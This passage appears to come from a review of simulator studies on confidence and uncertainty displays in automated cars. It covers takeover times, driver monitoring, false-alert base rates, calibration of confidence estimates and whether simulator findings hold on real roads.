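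## What the studies have in common and where they differ

All the main experiments put drivers in a simulator and compared a display with a plainer one or with none. They differed in how much of the driving the car did, what else the drivers were doing and how often the automation failed.

| Experiment | Level | Drivers | Display | Comparison | Secondary task | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
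| Seppelt and Lee, 2007 (online 2006) | 1 | 24 | Moving shape | No display | Listening and answering aloud | Up to 44 in 20 minutes |
| Beller and colleagues, 2013 | 1 or 3 (accounts differ) | Two groups | Uncertain face | No face | Yes | In some of the unclear situations |
| Helldin and colleagues, 2013 | About 3 | 59 | Seven-bar scale | No scale | Reading or eating sweets | Takeovers in snow |
| Kunze and colleagues, 2019 | 3 | 34 | Heartbeat and red cue | Takeover request alone | Letter search on a tablet | 1 in 20 minutes |
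| Kunze's thesis, 2019 | 3 | 24 | Light strip and vibrating seat | Heartbeat | Letter search on a tablet | 1 in 20 minutes |
| Gaspar and colleagues, 2019 | 3 | 60 | Bar, with or without a chime | Takeover request alone | Quiz on a tablet | 8 in 40 minutes, 2 of them silent |
| Hopkins, 2019 | 2 | 36 | Seven-level scale | Takeover request with the same beep | Phrase search on a tablet | 2 in 6 minutes |
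| Lu and colleagues, 2019 | 3 | 38 | Monitoring request | Takeover request alone | Games on a tablet | 2 per drive |
| He and colleagues, 2020 or later | 2 | 48 | TORAC or STTORAC | Status display | Phrase search on a touchscreen | 4 in 24 minutes |
| Gerber and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 215 | Bar, interruptions or both | Video only | Documentaries | None |

Most of the experiments that required takeovers found some benefit, but the effects on monitoring and on the secondary task went in both directions.

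| Experiment | Monitoring | Takeover | Secondary task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seppelt and Lee | Gaze not reported | Sooner in traffic, no difference in rain | Faster answers in rain |
| Beller and colleagues | More attention to the road, judging by the secondary task | Longer time to collision | Less in critical situations |
| Helldin and colleagues | Looked away for longer | Faster | Kept up for longer |
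| Kunze and colleagues | Three times as much looking at the road in fog | Wider margin, no faster first response | Half as many tasks in thick fog |
| Kunze's thesis | More looking at the road than with the heartbeat | Wider margin | No significant difference |
| Gaspar and colleagues | Looked up sooner after the request | Faster with the chime, but no faster steering | Scores not reported |
| Hopkins | Gaze not reported | About 2 seconds sooner | No significant difference |
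| Lu and colleagues | Eyes on the road far more often when the request came | Braked 0.44 seconds sooner | No significant difference in looking away between crossings |
| He and colleagues | Less attention to traffic cues with TORAC | Longer gap with both displays when drivers had to act | More looking at the touchscreen with TORAC, less with STTORAC |
| Gerber and colleagues | Less looking at the video with interruptions, no significant change with the bar alone | None required | No significant difference in quiz scores |

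### Unequal notice

In nearly all these experiments, drivers with the display learned of trouble earlier than the comparison group did. In Beller's experiment, for example, the display was a face that appeared 3 seconds before an uncertain situation. According to Hopkins, it raised the minimum time to collision by 1.1 seconds on average.

Hopkins's scale began to fall well before the beep that both groups heard. Drivers with the scale took control 1.8 seconds sooner than those without it in the predictable failures (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.4) and 2.2 seconds sooner in the unpredictable ones (0.5 to 3.8). In the predictable failures, their odds of taking control before the failure were about 40 times as high (3 to 534). The difference in odds was probably large, but the interval is too wide to show how large.

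Drivers with the scale also steered more smoothly in the predictable failures, partly because they acted early. A driver who took over before the car reached the intersection only had to drive straight on, while a driver who waited had to pull the car out of the turning lane. Smoother steering therefore doesn't show that the scale made drivers better at handling a failure that had already begun.

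A 2017 review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Hopkins summarises, found that experiments gave drivers between 0 and 30 seconds of notice, averaging 6.4. The Iowa comparison group was at the bottom of that range, with almost no notice.

In two comparisons of confidence displays, one in Iowa and one in Kunze's thesis, drivers got the same amount of notice with each display. In both, drivers did better with the signal they could detect without looking at it.

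### Competition for the eyes

Drivers with a display did better than drivers without one at Seppelt and Lee's spoken restaurant task, but worse at Kunze's letter search, which occupied their eyes. A display's effect on how well drivers do a second task therefore depends on the task as well as on the display.

Research on takeover requests gives an idea of how long a silent visual signal can go unnoticed. *Designing Human-Machine Interaction for Trustworthy Automated Vehicles* (Kim, 2024) collects results from experiments that presented requests to different senses. In one, by Politis and colleagues, 21 drivers playing a game on a tablet took 6.9 seconds to respond to a purely visual request and 2.2 seconds to a sound. In another, by Naujoks and colleagues, 16 drivers reading magazines took 6.2 seconds to put their hands on the wheel after a visual request and 2.3 seconds when a sound came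 with it.

Those visual signals told drivers to take over at once. A bar that loses one segment is less conspicuous, so drivers would probably take even longer to notice it. If a display warns 5 seconds ahead, a driver using a tablet might not look at it until those 5 seconds have passed.

Adding a visual signal to a sound does not always help. In an experiment by Roche and colleagues with 40 drivers, the average response took 3.2 seconds with sound alone and 4.6 seconds with both. Kim notes that such a delay may be dangerous when time is short, but may also mean that drivers are working out what is happening before they act.

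### Permission to look away

Level 2 drivers must watch the road, but the Level 2 experiments by Hopkins and by He and colleagues both gave participants a task that required looking away and offered them money for doing it. Hopkins told drivers they would earn 20 cents for each correct answer and lose 40 cents for each wrong one, with deductions for poor driving, though every driver received the full $8 bonus.

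The descriptions of the two experiments don't mention a system that asked drivers to look back at the road after 5 seconds of looking away, as UN Regulation No 171 now requires. Such a system would remind drivers regularly however confident the car was, so a confidence display might add less than it did in the simulator.

Hopkins suggests that the level of automation may explain why the early displays had opposite effects on the secondary task. By her account, the cars in Beller's and Stockert's experiments controlled only speed, and drivers with a display did less of the task. Helldin's car also steered, and drivers with the scale did more. Later results don't fit this pattern. Drivers with Kunze's heartbeat display did less of the letter search although the car did all the driving, while TORAC led Level 2 drivers to look at the touchscreen more.

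Hopkins's own results don't fit it either. In the 30 seconds before an unpredictable failure, drivers used the tablet 40% less with the reliability scale and 26% less with the takeover request than they did without any display. The difference between the two displays was not significant, although the scale had been falling for most of the 30 seconds and the request came only 6 seconds before the failure. Drivers may not have put the tablet aside much sooner despite the scale's earlier warning.

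### How often the automation failed

Seppelt and Lee's cruise control could fail every 27 seconds, Hopkins's car failed every 3 minutes, and the Iowa car failed every 5 minutes. Gaspar and colleagues cite an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people monitored automation poorly when its reliability was high and constant, but not when it varied between high and low. Most of these simulated cars were closer to the varying condition, while a good production car is closer to the constant one.

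The experiments also differed in how often a signal meant something. Two in seven alerts did in the 2015 experiment by Louw and colleagues, while every drop in Hopkins's scale did.

In the Iowa drive, the bar dropped ten times, and six of those drops preceded a failure. A driver who saw the bar turn yellow could therefore expect a failure 60% of the time. The car failed eight times, and the bar dropped before six of those failures, so it anticipated 75% of them. The first percentage tells drivers whether a drop is worth a look, and it depends heavily on how often the car fails:

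share of drops that precede a failure = *h* × *f* ÷ (*h* × *f* + *a*)

Here *h* is the share of failures that the display predicts, *f* is failures per hour and *a* is false drops per hour. The Iowa car failed 12 times an hour, and the display predicted 9 of those failures. With 6 false drops an hour, this gives 9 ÷ (9 + 6), or 60%.

Now take an invented car that fails once in 100 hours, with a display that still anticipates 75% of failures:

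| Car | Failures per hour | False drops per hour | Share of drops that precede a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa simulator | 12 | 6 | 60% |
| Invented car, same false drops | 0.01 | 6 | 0.12% |
| Invented car, one false drop in 10 hours | 0.01 | 0.1 | 7% |
| Invented car, one false drop in 200 hours | 0.01 | 0.005 | 60% |

If false drops were as frequent as in Iowa, someone who drove the hypothetical car for an hour a day would see one meaningful drop and 800 false ones in about four and a half months. Even with only one false drop every 10 hours, 13 out of 14 drops would be false. To keep 60% of drops meaningful, false drops would have to become 1,200 times rarer, as failures do.

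This calculation somewhat underrates a graded display. A bar at 90% means the car should cope nine times out of ten, and if it does, the display is exactly right. However, drivers who see nine drops pass without a failure may learn to ignore the tenth.

High reliability also makes a graded bar hard to design. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a car fails in one of a million situations in clear weather and one of a thousand in fog. Failure is a thousand times more likely in fog, but the car's confidence falls only from 99.9999% to 99.9%, which would shorten a 10-centimetre bar by a tenth of a millimetre. A designer could stretch the scale so that the bar fell by half in fog, but drivers would then see a half-empty bar in 999 situations that the car handled for every one in which it failed.

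### Where the confidence figure comes from

None of these experiments used a live estimate from driving software. Most relied on signals the experimenters had scripted, and Gerber and colleagues used expert ratings. The green bars in TORAC came from a calculation of braking distance, but the simulator supplied exact positions and speeds, which a real car has to measure.

These methods are reasonable for testing how drivers respond to good information, but they cannot show whether a car could supply it. That depends on whether the car's confidence estimates are calibrated and whether they distinguish hard cases from easy ones. If calibrated software reports 90% confidence in each of 1,000 detections, about 100 of them should be wrong. A program that was right 86% of the time and always reported 86% would be perfectly calibrated, but its bar would look the same in hard cases as in easy ones.

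In *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction*, Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) used real software. They ran two neural networks on videos filmed from a car in Ulm, Germany. One network coloured each pixel it classified as part of a vehicle, a person or a traffic sign. The other predicted whether pedestrians would cross, and an icon above each pedestrian showed the prediction.

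The colouring network scored 86.1% on a standard measure of overlap, which divides the area shared by the network's colouring and the correct answer by the total area that either covers. If a pedestrian fills 100 pixels and the network colours 100, 80 of them correctly, the overlap is 80 ÷ 120, or 67%. The crossing network scored 83.1% for average precision, which is higher when the network finds more of the right cases and adds fewer false ones.

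These scores measure how often the networks are right, but not how well they detect their own errors, which a confidence bar requires. Even networks with high scores make many errors in city traffic, and viewers of the videos had mixed reactions to the inconsistent detections and predictions.

A viewer watching the road can still notice when the network has missed a pedestrian, because that pedestrian stays uncoloured. Jansen and colleagues cite research by Woide and colleagues in which showing detected vehicles built trust only if people could check them against the road, and showing vehicles that weren't there undermined trust.

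A manufacturer would also find it hard to verify a confidence estimate for a reliable car. A car that fails once in 100 hours on average still has a 5% chance of completing 300 hours without a failure. Testers would need several times as many hours to estimate the failure rate precisely, and they would have to repeat the test for each level of the bar.

### Repeated use

Most drivers in these experiments used a display for less than an hour, while car owners would use it for years. Kunze and colleagues cited the 2017 study by Large and colleagues as evidence that drivers come to miss changes in an uncertainty display. Jansen and colleagues appear to cite the same study, but they report that trust remained stable over five consecutive days of automated driving and that the study did not examine the effects of uncertainty displays. If both accounts concern the same experiment, the missed changes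 may have been an incidental observation, not a test result.

Hopkins describes a study by Beggiato and colleagues (2015) that makes the decline in attention plausible. Drivers in that study trusted the automation more as they became familiar with it, and the more they trusted it, the less information they wanted from it.

Jansen and colleagues had 50 people in the United States watch videos of an 8-minute morning commute and an 8-minute evening commute each day for three days. Participants watched the videos on their own screens, with the networks' overlays. The videos represented a car at Level 4 or 5, so nobody had to be ready to take over.

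| Rating | Day 1 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.43 | 3.92 |
| Predictability, from 1 to 5 | 3.83 | 4.05 |
| Perceived safety, from −3 to 3 | 0.94 | 1.60 |

All three increases were significant, but the changes in situation awareness and mental workload were not. Every participant saw the overlays, so trust may have risen simply because people had watched several journeys end safely. The same networks produced the overlays on all three days, so the higher trust was not necessarily better calibrated. The study did not record where people looked, so it cannot show whether they began to ignore the overlays. The study suggests that seeing a car's mistakes for three days need not put people off, at least when those mistakes have no consequences.

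### What the reviews add

Kim's review, first published in 2021, started with 180 papers and kept 25 that measured how an interface affected takeover time at Level 3 or above. Of its 27 reported results, 17 showed significantly faster responses, three slower ones and eight no significant effect. These add up to 28, so the review seems to have miscounted one result. The count also gives an experiment with 16 drivers the same weight as one with 101.

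Only three of the 25 papers tested a display of what the system could do: those by Helldin, by Kunze and by White and colleagues. White's team showed 49 drivers coloured icons for the car's sensing capability and for hazards outside. Drivers took over significantly faster with the display in the studies by Helldin and White, but not in Kunze's. The benefit in White's study may have come from the hazard icons.

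Kim excluded 30 papers because they did not report takeover time. This makes the remaining results easier to compare but leaves out displays tested only for their effect on monitoring. A display can also have a benefit that does not show up in takeover time, as Kunze's heartbeat display did. The more advanced interface improved situation awareness in all five reviewed studies that measured it, and the improvement was significant in four.

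Gerber and colleagues tested interruptions without takeovers, but an experiment in the review by Köhn and colleagues included takeovers. It interrupted a film every 30 seconds to show drivers the road ahead. The 53 participants took over sooner and had better situation awareness when the film was interrupted. The interruptions came at fixed intervals, whatever the car's confidence, so a display may not need a confidence estimate to produce this benefit.

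Other reviews are broader. Kim describes meta-analyses by Zhang and colleagues (2019) and by Weaver and colleagues (2020), which examined influences such as the time available and whether a takeover request is seen, heard or felt. *Human-Vehicle Interaction to Support Driver's Situation Awareness in Automated Vehicles*, by Capallera, Angelini and colleagues, reviewed 37 articles on keeping drivers aware of their surroundings. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *HMI and Automation Design Recommendations* (2022) proposed design guidelines based on the literature on takeover requests. Safe-D (2021) reviewed the factors that make takeovers safe and ran a simulator experiment on silent failures, which it identified as a gap in the research.

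### From the simulator to the road

Kim's criteria allowed experiments in real vehicles, but all 25 papers that met them used simulators, so the review cannot show whether the effects carry over to the road. Simulator studies might get takeover times wrong but still rank two displays correctly, and the ranking matters more when choosing between displays. But the ranking could also change on the road if real danger made drivers check their surroundings so often that a display added little.

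Gaspar and colleagues suggest that people may be more willing to put a secondary task ahead of driving in a simulator, where they face much less danger than on the road.

The controls can also affect a takeover. In Hopkins's simulator, drivers switched off lane keeping by turning the wheel at least 5 degrees. When she tried a threshold of 6 degrees or slightly more in pilot tests, drivers often steered too far and ended up in oncoming traffic. With a lower threshold, they switched the system off by accident when they rested their hands on the wheel. A one-degree change in this threshold could change how dangerous a takeover looked, regardless of what the display showed.

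Hopkins also describes a 2018 study by Kraft and colleagues that used a display on the centre console of a test vehicle. One version had six indicators, including ones showing whether the car had recognised the vehicle ahead and the lane markings. The other showed only the status of the automated systems. Drivers were more accepting of the six-indicator version, but spent significantly more time looking at it than at the road. This agrees with the simulator evidence that a detailed visual display takes up drivers' attention as well as directing it.

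Real cars can also confuse drivers in ways that most of these experiments could not show, because most of the simulated cars had only one automated mode, which the experimenters explained beforehand. In Kim's on-road study, 16 people drove a car in which a hidden operator simulated automation at Levels 1, 2 and 3, and some lost track of which mode the car was in. Kim also surveyed 838 people separately and, for certain situations, found no dominant view of who controls the car after the driver brakes, steers or accelerates. In a car with several modes, drivers could read a full confidence bar correctly and still be wrong about whether they had to watch the road.
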